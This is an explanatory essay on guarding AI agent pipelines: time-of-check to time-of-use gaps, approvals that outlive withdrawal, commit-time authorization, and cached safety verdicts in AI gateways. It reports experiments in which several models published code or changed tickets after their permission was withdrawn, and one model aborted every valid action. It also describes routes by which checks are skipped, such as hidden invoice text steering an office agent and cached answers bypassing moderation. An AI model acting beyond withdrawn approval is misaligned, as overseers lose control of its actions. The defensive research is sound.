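Small habits of the agent can also affect how many commands people have to approve. Li replayed recorded work by coding agents and found that ShellPlan accepted 343 of 456 read-only steps in one collection and none of 108 in another. Every command in the second collection began by changing folders, which ShellPlan doesn't support. That limitation and one missing program accounted for about 90% of the refusals, so adding support for both would probably recover most of the refused steps. Until then, a team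 whose agent starts every command this way would have to approve each one by hand.

A parser for PDFs or images can't be this small, because the formats are complicated and users expect all of them to work. The pipeline can still start with quick checks of the original file's size, type and signature. It can then run the parser in an isolated process without network access or passwords, so that a bug in the parser can do less damage.

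### Signatures that cover the original bytes

A digital signature covers exact bytes. If a pipeline extracts the text of a signed invoice, or even just changes the file's line endings, the signature no longer matches. Converting the file before running any checks would therefore make the integrity check useless.

The solution is to run each check on the form it is meant for. When a supplier's signed PDF arrives, the office agent's pipeline can verify the signature on the original file, extract the text in an isolated process, scan the extracted text, and give the model exactly that text. The signature establishes where the file came from, and the content check covers what the model reads. Neither covers the extraction step, where a software bug could add or lose a line, so an operator who needs to explain a mistake will want the original file, the extracted text and the version of the extraction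 software.

Checking both forms can also make sense for content, because the original may contain evidence that conversion removes, such as an encoding that no ordinary supplier would use. Liu and colleagues keep the original parts of each command next to the converted version, so later checks can apply their rules to either.

Liu and colleagues' results don't isolate the benefit of converting disguised commands to plain form before checking them. The published scores imply that their checker caught 222 of 250 disguised dangerous commands and blocked 29 of 250 harmless ones. A simple pattern filter caught 98 and blocked one. But their checker also has 139 pattern rules to the filter's 22, as well as several other kinds of analysis. When they removed parts of the checker to measure what each contributed, they removed later stages and kept the conversion. Conversion probably explains some of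 the difference, since a pattern can't match a disguised command, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

### Texts with no canonical reading

A file system defines a canonical form for file paths, but no equivalent standard exists for text that a language model reads. The model can translate, decode or infer content that no earlier step in the pipeline has converted, and it may interpret the same sentence differently depending on the surrounding conversation. A second model used as a checker may not reach the same interpretation. Even perfect decoding and normalization therefore can't guarantee that the check and the model interpret the content in the same way.

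This is a good reason not to expect too much from canonicalizing text, but the pipeline can still remove differences that have a standard solution, such as those in encodings and accents. It can also check again after the model proposes an action. If hidden text in an invoice leads the office agent to try to email the company's accounts to a stranger, the proposed tool call names a recipient and an attachment. A policy check can compare the recipient with a list of permitted addresses without working out how the model interpreted the invoice.

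The operating system can also limit what a shell command does, however the command is written. Anthropic warns that a rule against a particular command covers the way the agent usually writes it but "isn't a security boundary around the program", which someone can start in other ways. It recommends sandboxing to restrict file and network access regardless of the command's text. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* also describes a sandbox that restricts what commands can access, so users don't have to rely only on approval prompts.

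A sandbox is most useful as a second line of defence if a mistaken approval can't switch it off. In Microsoft's code editor, approving a command does not expand what the command can access in the sandbox, according to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*. In Codex, by contrast, a rule that allows a command also lets it run outside the sandbox without asking. If the rule matches a command that does more than the rule's author expected, neither the filter nor the sandbox will stop it. For this reason, Li recommends deciding whether to allow a command separately from whether to let it run outside the sandbox.

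Judging effects has limits too. Microsoft's sandbox covers supported processes but not every tool, so an agent could still send a harmful email through a tool it is permitted to use. A list of permitted recipients would not stop an email that gives false figures to a colleague on the list. When a chatbot gives someone dangerous instructions, the text itself is the harm and there is no later action to examine, so the content check has to judge the answer directly, preferably together with the question that prompted it.

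## Changes between the check and the action

A check can examine the right form of an input and reach the right verdict, but still fail to protect the system if the input or the rules change before the system acts. For example, someone might edit the approved script, a manager might withdraw permission, or the price on a web page might go up. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, and it violates premise 2. If *s*₁ is the state of the world when the check runs and *s*₂ is its state when the action takes effect, the system needs the verdict for *s*₂ but has only the verdict for *s*₁.

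### From Unix files to AI agents

The classic examples come from Unix file systems. Some Unix programs have more rights than the people who start them. Before writing to a file on a user's behalf, such a program checks with the operating system that the user may write to the file with a certain name, and then opens the file with that name. If another program changes the name to point to the system's password file between these two steps, the privileged program overwrites the password file, even though the result of the check was correct at the time.

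In 2004, Drew Dean and Alan Hu proved that no portable, deterministic technique makes this pair of requests safe. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists repairs that avoid the problem. A program can open the file first and do everything else through the open file, so that a later change to the name makes no difference. It can use a system call that checks and acts in one atomic step. To update a file, it can prepare the new version separately and swap it in all at once.

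The flaw can do damage without an attacker. In October 2025, Amazon Web Services had a major outage after its automation applied an outdated plan for a database service's internet addresses, and the addresses disappeared.

Agents make the gap between the check and the action much longer. Two Unix system calls usually run within a tiny fraction of a second of each other, whereas an agent may spend ten seconds deciding what to do with a page it has read. Human approval can take a day, and by then the records may have changed enough that the approved action is no longer appropriate.

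### Two faults that look like a TOCTOU flaw

Suppose the office agent asks a manager to approve an email with a spreadsheet attached, and a colleague replaces the spreadsheet after the manager approves the email and before the agent sends it. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, because the manager was right to approve the original email, but the agent sends a version the manager never checked.

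Suppose an approval dialog shows a message's recipient but not its attachment. The manager approves, and the agent sends a file the manager never saw. The approval never covered that action, even though nothing changed in between. Checking the approval again just before sending would not help, because the record would be just as incomplete. The dialog has to show, and the record has to store, everything the action will do.

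A late verdict can also look like a TOCTOU flaw. A content check that runs as an observer may find confidential accounts in the spreadsheet only after the email has gone. Rechecking would not help, because nothing changed in between, so the pipeline has to hold the email until the verdict arrives.

### Checks that run while the model works

Input guardrails in OpenAI's agent kit monitor the agent without making it wait by default, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation for the JavaScript version. Developers can also attach guardrails to individual tools, which run before every call and can reject it, but the kit's built-in tools for running shell commands, editing files and operating a computer bypass these guardrails. For security testing, where an agent may attack only the systems its client has agreed to, OpenAI tells developers to review each sensitive call before it runs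 and to refuse it if the review times out.

When checks run in parallel, as in MAS-Guard, and some of them rewrite the text, for instance to mask phone numbers, the outcome depends on which check finishes first. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns that such changes can lead to wrong results. A check that modifies its input should therefore run before the others start.

Streamed answers force a choice between speed and control. A chatbot usually displays its answer as the model writes it, so a check on the complete answer comes after the user has read most of it. The alternative is to check the answer in chunks, and two large suppliers have opposite defaults:

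- In NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, the user receives each chunk before the check runs on it. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives the default chunk size as 200 tokens, plus 50 tokens carried over from the chunk before so that the check can follow a sentence across the boundary. If the check finds a problem, the stream stops, but the user has already received the offending chunk. One setting reverses the order, at the cost of a delay for each chunk.
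- Amazon Bedrock holds chunks back until the check has finished, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Developers can choose an asynchronous mode that sends chunks at once and blocks only those that follow a detection. This mode doesn't support masking sensitive information, presumably because a service can't mask text it has already sent.

When a monitor observes without blocking, a delay in detection does less damage on streamed text than on tool calls. The user may see a few extra sentences during a delay in which an agent could delete a database.

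*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a gate with parallel work. The system holds each finished sentence in a buffer while a small model judges the answer so far and the main model writes the next sentence. The user receives a sentence only after it has passed. Because the two models run in parallel, the check adds little delay apart from a short wait at the start.

The check still has to judge an unfinished answer, and a sentence that looks harmless alone may turn out to be the first step of dangerous instructions. SentGuard detected 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, averaged over five test sets. When detection takes two sentences, the first has already reached the user. SentGuard also flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point, with rates from about 4% to 15% on the individual test sets. A monitor described in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) checks every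 token and stops an answer when enough of them look harmful. It performed about as well as models that read complete answers, although it saw only the first 18% of the tokens on average. The user sees that 18% too unless a buffer holds it back.

### Changes between two tool calls

The remaining gaps are true TOCTOU flaws. Research on them in agents is young. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a literature review from July 2026, found two papers on the subject.

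The earlier paper, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), started from 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which agents handle bank accounts, chat messages, travel bookings and office documents. It excluded prompt-injection tasks and tasks with only one tool call, which left 66. It found a possible TOCTOU flaw in 56 of these, where one call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes that it hasn't changed. This count measures how often the opportunity arises, but gives little indication of how often anything would change between the two calls.

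They tried a defence at each of three stages:

- Before planning, a language model rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53. Lilienthal and Hong suspect that the requests were too explicit to leave much choice of tools.
- During the run, a monitor watched for risky pairs of tool calls and stopped the agent when one appeared. GPT-4o had labelled the pairs in advance from the tools' descriptions. The monitor recognized 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's model solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
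- At the tool level, the system merged risky pairs into a single tool. In the chat environment, the average time between the two calls fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer stopped to think between them.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the gap shrank from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. If the percentages refer to all 66 tasks, the improvement is about three tasks. The 12% is also far below the share of plans that were vulnerable (55 of 66), so the two figures apparently measure different things.

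Merging the tools is the most promising of the three, but it has two limits. Lilienthal and Hong call the merged tools atomic, yet a gap of 0.08 seconds remains, and nothing they describe stops another program from making a change during that gap. Merging also works only if the model has no decision to make between the calls, so it would not work for an agent that has to read a contract before deciding whether to sign it.

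### Changes within one browsing step

A browsing agent can have the same problem within a single step. It observes the page, then spends several seconds choosing an action while the page keeps running. Jiang and colleagues saw this on the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement can load over the spot the agent is about to click.

One study tested ten popular open-source agents on nine web pages built for the test and five real websites. In each case, the layout moved, a value such as a price or the remaining stock changed, or something with a time limit, such as a one-time password, expired. All ten agents failed every case where a value changed or something expired, and seven also failed every case where the layout moved.

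The three agents that coped with moving layouts identify page elements by their names in the page's code. If the intended button has moved, they still find it, and if it has gone, the action usually fails without clicking anything else. Most of the other agents click at screen coordinates, where a different button may have appeared. Identifying an element by name is similar to keeping a file open between the check and the action. It does not help if the button is still the right one but the ticket price has risen from $500 to $700.

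Some of these failures would matter little in practice. On one real site, for example, an agent failed if it reported a share price that had changed a few seconds earlier. None of the agents handled changing values, but the results don't show how often an ordinary user would lose money.

The fix is to monitor the page while the model reasons. The browser records added or removed elements, changed text and shifts in layout, and the system checks this record immediately before the action. If anything relevant has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. Jiang and colleagues added this monitor to one agent that had failed all 14 cases, then ran each case ten times, and no case failed. Instructing the agent to be careful about page updates made no difference. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds per step, compared with 5 to 15 seconds for the model's reasoning.

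There is a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last check of the record and the click. In a simple model where the planning time is equally likely to be anything from *a* to *b* seconds, a page change at a fixed moment has a probability of at most *w*/(*b* − *a*) of falling into a gap of *w* seconds. For planning times between 10 and 15 seconds, the upper limit is 0.13/5, or 2.6%. When Jiang and colleagues deliberately timed changes to fall into the gap, two or three in 1,000 got through, depending on how they chose the time.

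These results measure prevented failures rather than completed tasks, and a monitor that stops at every relevant change prevents such failures almost by definition. Advertisements and live prices change constantly, so the agent may rarely get to act on some pages. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge these unnecessary stops.

Closing the gap completely would require browser support. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an agent could submit an action together with a condition, such as the identity of the button, and the browser would act only if the condition still held. Web services already have a similar standard feature called If-Match, which lets a program tell a server to apply a change only if the record still has the version number that the program read. This protects against a changed record but not against a withdrawn approval, which may be stored elsewhere.

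### Seventeen approvals that failed

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) looked for approvals that failed in products people use. The paper collects 17 advisories about faults that the makers have since fixed in Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent), OpenClaw (an open-source agent) and Claude Code.

In five of them, an approval stayed in effect after something relevant had changed, much like an old verdict in a cache. OpenClaw could run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it, the example given for premise 2. It could also run a different program after a change to the list of folders where the system looks for programs, follow a link that now led to another folder, or carry out a queued action after the operator had tightened the rules. In Cursor, approving the configuration entry for an external tool also covered commands that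 someone put into the entry later.

The other 12 involved no change. Some products did not show the user all of a command's arguments. In one case, a permanent approval for one exact command also covered the same program with other arguments. In another, an approval to run something on one machine worked on a different machine. Claude Code could install a plugin from a branch with the same name as the approved version.

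The makers' labels support the distinction. They assigned MITRE's entry for time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaws to four of the five faults in which an approval stayed in force after a change, and to none of the other 12. Closing every gap between check and action would therefore leave most of these faults in place.

The ratio of 12 to 5 does not show how common the two faults are in general, because thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw and Santos-Grueiro excluded several related kinds of fault, such as errors in parsing commands and actions that ran without any approval.

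Each fix checks one fact, usually when the action executes. OpenClaw, for instance, now compares the script with a copy taken at approval. Some agent frameworks do not check again. According to Santos-Grueiro, LangChain's approval feature and OpenHands, a kit for building coding agents, execute an approved call without rereading the approval or the state of the outside world. OpenAI's kit looks up the decision at execution and ties it to the call and its arguments.

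### What a complete justification contains

Santos-Grueiro proposes a general rule called commit-time authorization. At the moment an effect becomes permanent, at least one complete and current justification must cover exactly that effect. A justification has up to five parts. His running example is an agent that tries to change the status of ticket 42 in a support system.

| Part | What it establishes | For ticket 42 |
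|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone with authority has approved this exact effect and has not withdrawn the approval | Approval 3 is live |
| Supporting facts | The facts on which the approval depended still hold | The ticket is still at version 7, as when approval 3 was given |
| Dependencies | Steps that must come first have finished | The approval is final |
| Binding | The request is the one that the approval names | The ticket number, operation and content match |
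| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled this line of work | No separate condition |

Every justification needs a grant and a binding, and the policy for each kind of action determines which other parts it needs. If the agent sends a request for ticket 99, the binding fails, even though approval 3 is live and neither ticket has changed. This is the fault in the 12 advisories. If the ticket advances to version 8, the supporting facts no longer hold, which is a TOCTOU flaw.

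Checking all the parts is still not enough if the system checks them separately. Suppose these events happen in order:

1. A manager gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7.
2. Someone edits the ticket, which is now at version 8.
3. The manager gives approval 4 for version 8.
4. The manager withdraws approval 4. Approval 3 remains live.

The system checks for a live approval and finds approval 3. It then checks for a justification that names the current version of the ticket and finds the one prepared for approval 4. Both are authentic and current, so the change goes ahead. But approval 3 was for an earlier version of the ticket and approval 4 is no longer valid, so no valid approval covers this change to the current version.

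The error is in the order of "some" and "every". Let *V*(*J*, *p*) mean that required part *p* of justification *J* is valid. The rule requires some justification in which every part is valid, ∃*J* ∀*p* *V*(*J*, *p*). The faulty system checks only that every part is valid in some justification, ∀*p* ∃*J* *V*(*J*, *p*). The first condition implies the second, but not the reverse.

To fix this, Santos-Grueiro makes every signed fact name the justification it belongs to and rejects any mixture. A valid alternative still counts, so if the manager had withdrawn approval 3 and left approval 4 in force, the change could have gone ahead under approval 4. In a test with LangChain, the system refused a mixture of two approvals but applied the change when Santos-Grueiro removed the comparison of names. None of the 17 advisories describes a mixture, so the fault is known only from constructed cases so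 far.

### What agents do when an approval disappears

An agent might notice such changes and stop, which would make a final check less important. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that ended in a permanent change, such as an update to a ticket. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner of the approval or of one of its conditions withdrew or changed it. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often each agent completed its task through an unauthorized change, with no final check to stop it.

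| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's service refused many requests as possible cyberattacks, so its results come from a selected group of tasks.

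Without a signal, agents often had no way to know that their approval no longer held. Their ordinary reading tools could have revealed 14 of the 36 changes, but the agents still mostly went ahead in those cases, including GPT in 8 of the 14 and Gemma in 13. A notice helped all five agents. Some failures remained, partly because of the order of steps. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, it had sent its final change together with the preparatory step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only the agents that used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none.

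Models can still make bad decisions when they are told whether a record is valid. In a separate study, the models saw an explicit result showing whether the record behind an action was still valid, and could only commit or abort the action. Qwen committed 207 of 215 invalid actions. The other models committed few or no invalid actions but aborted many valid ones. GPT aborted all 54 valid actions and sought to verify the record again, which the set-up did not allow.

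The coding tasks were closer to real work. Agents running on OpenHands fixed old bugs in the widely used Python library Requests, tested the result and published it. In some runs, the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to production after the agent had read it. Without a final check on the permission, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published in all 12 of these runs. Their code passed its tests, so a scorer that looks only at the result would count these runs as successes. With the check, none of the 12 publications to production went through, while all 12 with valid permission did.

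After a refusal, these three agents published to a separately approved staging area in 11 cases and stopped in one. The instructions had named staging as the fallback, so the result shows that agents can follow a fallback they are given. Qwen and Gemma mostly failed to finish the work even with valid permission, so their runs are little use for studying approvals.

### Where the last check has to run

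These experiments show that agents can't be relied on to notice a change, but they don't establish how late the final check has to be. Santos-Grueiro compared placing that check at several different points. The approval service and the ticket service ran separately. The approval changed after the agent had prepared its request, while the ticket stayed the same. Each combination ran 15 times, with the same outcome every time.

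| Final check | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change applied | Change applied |
| Ticket version only, in the same step as the write | Change applied | Change applied |
| Approval and ticket read again just before the write | Refused | Change applied |
| Single-use reservation from the approval service, used up in the same step as the write | Refused | Refused |

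The method in the second row is atomic but checks the wrong fact. The third method checks the right facts, but leaves a gap between the check and the write. Only the last method refused in both situations, and all the methods allowed changes with a valid approval. Each method's design determines its outcomes, so the repetitions confirm that the software works as intended but add no statistical weight.

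A test with LangChain shows why the agent can't catch a problem that arises between the check and the action. The model saw the ticket's state when it requested a change, but LangChain executed the change after a later approval without giving the model another turn. In 23 runs, LangChain applied 28 changes that were no longer authorized. In matched runs, an added component checked the approval and the ticket's state just before the tool ran and refused all 28.

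An agent can invalidate its own approval. In one case, all five models sent two changes together, both approved for version 7 of the same ticket. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second no longer applied. LangChain without the added checks made both changes, but with the checks it refused the second.

For facts that a service can look up quickly, the decisive check therefore seems to belong in the same atomic step as the effect. Content checks are harder to place because a language model may need ten seconds to read a script, and a database can't sensibly hold a record locked for that long. The pipeline can instead run the slow check earlier, store its verdict with a hash of the exact script, and only compare hashes in the final step. The hash must also cover anything else the model considered, such as the conversation or the contents of a folder, because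 that may have changed too.

Early checks are useful even when they don't decide whether an action goes ahead. They save work on requests that would be refused anyway, and the agent can learn from them what is missing while it can still fix the problem. Santos-Grueiro's monitor, CommitGate, is an early check placed in front of the service that makes the change. In three test systems, a service that performed the complete final check itself was just as safe without CommitGate.

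On average, CommitGate took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to make the first decision on a request than a simpler program that enforced the same policy. This difference doesn't include all the time needed to check approvals at the last moment. The complete path, in which one service issues a reservation and another uses it up, took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Both times are short compared with the seconds a model spends on a single step.

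### What the atomic step takes for granted

Santos-Grueiro used the proof checker Lean to prove that, in his model, every permanent effect has a complete and valid justification at the moment it happens. The proof covers the design but not crash recovery or the Python programs that implement the design. It also assumes conditions that an operator has to ensure.

Every action must pass through the protected step. If the office agent has the database password and a shell, it can change a ticket while bypassing the ticket service's check. The protected step must also come before any request leaves the system, because a later refusal can't take back a confidential figure that an agent has already sent to an outside website as part of a search.

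The policy must also list every fact that matters. If it requires a live approval for running a script but doesn't cover the script's contents, the rewritten script passes, even though the check and the action run as one atomic step and the justification is valid. Listing too many facts can cause unnecessary refusals. When the policy tied approvals to the entire ticket, a change to a field the agent had never read caused three or four refusals per model. In another test, checks that depended on a counter for the whole service refused all nine harmless cases, while checks limited to facts about the action itself allowed all nine.

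Finally, the services that supply the facts must supply them accurately. Suppose the approval service signs a false statement that approval 3 was for version 8 of the ticket. All the parts then appear to belong to one justification, so the check accepts a change that nobody approved. Reusing an identifier for two justifications has the same effect. Signatures don't help, because the false statement has a valid signature.

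### When approvals and records belong to different services

An atomic step is easiest to build when one database holds both the approval and the record. Often the two belong to separate services, and the ticket service can't lock the approval service's data while it writes. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service checks the justification and issues a reservation for one exact change. The reservation can be used only once, expires after a set time, and specifies the ticket's version. The ticket service then makes the change and marks the reservation as used in one atomic step.

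This makes the final step atomic again, but only because the ticket service checks the reservation instead of the approval. If the approval service issues a reservation at time 10 that expires at time 12, and the manager withdraws the approval at time 11, the ticket service will still accept the change until time 12. With a lifetime of *τ* and clocks each accurate to within *ε*, a reservation can remain usable for up to *τ* + 2*ε* after it is issued. Prerequisite steps and the agent's right to continue can also lapse during this time without cancelling the reservation. The refusals in the last row of the earlier table are consistent with this, because in those runs the approval always disappeared before the service issued a reservation.

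A shorter reservation lifetime reduces the risk but makes more legitimate changes expire. When 16 agents on cloud machines in one location changed different tickets at once, about 96% of changes finished within a 100-millisecond limit and practically all within 300 milliseconds. In an earlier set-up where all 16 shared one client program, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds, because the reservations waited too long there. When 16 agents tried to change the same ticket, only one succeeded each time, however long the reservation lasted, because its change gave the ticket a new version number. Santos-Grueiro did not test services in different regions, where the delays would be longer.

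An approval can be withdrawn with immediate effect only if the approval service can cancel reservations or both services commit the action together. CONTINUITY, a 2026 design by Zheng and Yang, checks again at the final step that the original permit is still valid, so it refuses an action whose approval has been withdrawn, whereas Santos-Grueiro's reservation would still allow it. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, however, CONTINUITY accepted a permit given for version 7 of a ticket that had reached version 8. If an operator uses reservations, a withdrawn approval may keep working until the reservation expires, so payments should probably have a shorter expiry time than changes to a ticket's status.

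## Cached answers and cached verdicts

When a reservation still works after a manager has withdrawn the approval, the system is using a stored result instead of checking again. AI services reuse stored results on a much larger scale, usually by saving the answer to one request and returning it for later requests that look the same. This saves time and money but violates premise 3, that the pipeline computes every verdict afresh. A stored verdict that was right for the first person who asked, under the rules at the time, may be wrong for the person asking now.

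### Web caches and the Varnish flaw

A cache consists of stored earlier responses and the software that decides when to reuse them. The cache key is the information the software compares to find a matching response. *HTTP Caching* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the standard for web caches, requires the key to contain at least the request's method and the web address. If the key omits something that affects the response, visitors can get the wrong page, such as a German version for a French reader. The standard therefore lets a response list other parts of the request that must also match.

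Two more of its rules matter for AI services. A response has a limited lifetime, after which the cache normally has to check with the original server before reusing it. And a cache that serves several users must not reuse the response to a request that included login credentials, unless the response explicitly allows it.

In cache poisoning, an attacker gets a false or harmful response stored under a key that other people's requests will match. The attacker needs only one successful request, because the cache then serves that response to everyone whose request matches the key until the entry expires.

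On 16 March 2026, Varnish Cache (2026), the project behind a popular web cache, announced a flaw that could allow this. A web request usually gives the path of a page and names the site in a separate field, the Host header. It can instead give the full address, which the cache has to convert to the usual form. Varnish failed to do this when nothing followed the site's name in the address. It left the full address where the path should have been and the Host header as the sender had written it. If the cache passed this request to a server that accepts full addresses, the cache and the server could interpret it as a request for different pages.

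The repaired version changes the empty path to `/` and copies the site's name from the address into the Host header, according to the upgrade notes for Vinyl Cache, as the project is now called. The default rules now also reject most requests whose address doesn't start with a slash. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, lists the flaw as validation before canonicalization (CWE-180), with cache poisoning and authentication bypass as possible consequences. This is the same ordering mistake as in MITRE's file path example, but a cache can spread its effects to people who sent ordinary requests.

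MITRE rates the flaw's severity at 5.4 out of 10 and NVD rates it at 9.8, while Debian's *CVE-2026-34475* calls it a minor issue that a configuration rule can prevent. The lower ratings seem more realistic, since the flaw affects only a site's front page and only under certain configurations.

### Three things an AI service can store

The first is the model's internal state, the intermediate values a language model computes for every token as it reads a prompt. If many prompts begin with the same standing instructions, the service can compute the values for that part once and reuse them. NVIDIA's *KV Cache Reuse for NemoGuard NIM* calls this prefix caching. A classifier that uses it still reads the rest of each prompt and produces a new verdict, so Premise 3 holds.

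A pipeline can also cache the whole answer. An exact cache returns a stored answer only when the new request is identical to an earlier one. A semantic cache also returns one when the two requests are similar enough in meaning. When either cache returns a stored answer, the main model doesn't run.

The third thing a pipeline can cache is a safety verdict. NVIDIA's *Memory Model Cache* describes caching verdicts from the models that check content, topics and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) in NeMo Guardrails. Before calling one of these models, the software collapses repeated spaces in the prompt, computes a hash and looks for that hash in the cache. If it finds a match, it returns the earlier verdict. The output check covers the question and answer together, so its stored verdict is reused only when both recur.

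Exact matching ensures that a cached verdict is reused only for identical text, but the verdict can still be out of date. NVIDIA describes no expiry time and no policy version in the key. When the cache is full, it discards the least frequently used entries first, so an outdated verdict on a popular prompt would be among the last removed. Restarting the server empties the cache, so an operator could clear outdated verdicts by restarting it after every policy change. For services with many servers, however, NVIDIA suggests adapting the software to use a shared store that survives restarts. This would raise the hit rate, the share of requests that the cache can answer, but restarting would no longer clear outdated verdicts.

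A new policy may also automatically change the cache key. If the hash covers the checking model's full instructions, including the written rules, new rules produce a new hash and the old verdicts no longer match. If the hash covers only the user's message, the old verdicts still match. NVIDIA describes the hashed text as both "LLM prompts" and "user prompt", so operators should test which text is hashed.

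### Where to look up and store an answer

Without a cache, a request goes through the input checks, the model and the output checks. An answer cache adds a lookup and a storage step, and each can come before or after the checks. The operator can also recheck a stored answer each time a lookup finds it.

| Choice | What a cache hit saves | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup before the input checks | The input checks and the model call | The new request gets no verdict, even if the user has lost access or the rules have changed |
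| Lookup after the input checks | The model call | The request gets a fresh verdict, but the answer may be old |
| Storage before the output checks | The model call | Users can receive an answer that no check has passed, unless the checks run on every hit |
| Storage after the output checks | The model call and the output checks | The answer passed under the earlier rules, for the earlier user and question |
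| Rechecking on every hit | The model call | The answer can still be out of date or wrong in ways that the check doesn't cover |

Looking in the cache before running the input checks is harmless when the same user sends the same text under the same rules, because the text has already passed those checks. The risk comes from differences between the two requests that the cache key doesn't include.

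If an output check edits text, it is harder to decide whether to cache the answer before or after that check. Suppose the office agent masks salaries for most employees but not for the payroll team. If the cache stores the answer after the check, everyone receives the version made for the first person who asked, which could be unmasked. Storing the original answer and running the check on every cache hit gives each person the right version, but the cache then contains unmasked salaries and needs the same protection as the payroll records.

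For a service with sensitive data, the best default seems to be to look up the cached answer after the input checks and repeat the output checks on every hit. This gives up part of the saving from caching, but a small classifier usually costs much less to run than the main model. The output check should cover the stored answer together with the new question, because otherwise a harmless answer to a different question would pass.

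### The documented order in current gateways

An AI gateway is a server that passes requests from an organization's applications to models and applies shared rules on the way. API7 sells one based on Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway. The company's *Why Semantic AI Caching Needs Policy Boundaries* (2026) lists the order in which components run in version 3.10.3, released on 14 July 2026. Components with higher priority numbers run first. The cache has priority 1035 and the component that calls Amazon's content moderation service has 1031, so a request that the cache can answer never reaches that service. It also skips two other moderation components.

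In version 3.10.2, Amazon's moderation ran before the cache lookup. API7 later moved it after the lookup so that it could examine the decoded prompt that the model receives instead of the raw web request. This fixes a failure of premise 1 but makes premise 3 fail for anyone who also uses the cache. API7 tells operators to test moderation on both cache hits and misses when they upgrade, and to bypass the cache or ask the company about a different order if every request needs a fresh verdict.

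Apache APISIX (2026) also moved Amazon's moderation from priority 1050 to 1031 in version 3.18.0, the August release that introduced its answer cache. The upgrade notes recommend testing a permitted prompt, a forbidden one and a request in an unrecognized format, but they don't include a test of a prompt whose answer is already cached. A debugging header could help with such a test, because it now lists the components in the order they run.

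The gateway from the software company WSO2 runs rules in the order in which the operator lists them, according to WSO2's *Policy execution order*. Any rule can return an immediate response, which skips the remaining rules in that phase. The semantic cache is one of these rules, and in one WSO2 example it is attached to the connection with a particular model provider. WSO2's *Guardrail execution order* states that the organization's general guardrails run before the provider's rules on the way to the model. Input guardrails at the general level should therefore examine every request, whereas a provider-level guardrail listed after the cache would not examine requests answered from the cache.

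Operators should test whether the general-level output guardrails also check cached answers. WSO2 says an immediate response goes directly to the client, but it also describes the general and provider levels as separate hops. If the provider level's "client" is the general level, the output guardrails would still run.

Gateways also differ in which users share stored answers. By default, Apache APISIX's *ai-cache* keeps a separate cache for each route (an address with its own settings), which all users of that route share. An employee could therefore receive an answer produced for a manager on the same route, unless the operator adds the user's identity to the cache key. Traefik's *Semantic Cache* gives each caller a private partition by default, and operators must explicitly enable sharing. This default is closer to the web standard's rule on requests with login credentials.

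### A hypothetical policy change at noon

Suppose a service answers 40% of requests from its cache. Stored answers last 24 hours and don't go through the output checks again. At noon, the operator tightens the rules for answers. Right after noon, every cached answer was made under the old rules, so 40% of all the answers the service gives still reflect those rules.

After a policy change, the share of answers that reflect the old policy falls as old cache entries expire. If traffic is steady and a hit doesn't extend an entry's life, hits are spread evenly over entries of every age up to the lifetime of *T* hours. With hit rate *h*, the share *t* hours after the change is *h*(1 − *t*/*T*), which reaches zero at *t* = *T*.

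| Design | Noon | 1 p.m. | 6 p.m. | Midnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour expiry | 40% | 38% | 30% | 20% |
| 1-hour expiry | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 24-hour expiry, user in the key, hit rate now 20% | 20% | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| Policy version in the key | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Output checks repeated on every hit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The one-hour row keeps the hit rate at 40%, although a shorter lifetime would probably reduce it. Adding the user to the key helps here only because fewer requests match a cached entry. The main reason to add it is to stop one person's answer from reaching another, which a policy version alone wouldn't do. A company that serves several customers would need at least the customer's identity in the key, plus the user's if that customer's employees have different rights.

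If the cache key includes the policy version, no old entry matches after noon. The share of requests that reach the model jumps from 60% to 100%, then falls back as the cache refills. Repeating the checks avoids most of this jump because old answers that comply with the new rules remain usable. However, the service then has to run a check on every hit, even on days when no rule has changed.

An answer that reflects the old policy doesn't necessarily violate the new one. If the new rules forbid 1% of the cached answers that people receive, the 24-hour design would deliver about 40 forbidden answers per 10,000 requests just after noon. The other 3,960 cached answers would be acceptable, though not checked against the new rules.

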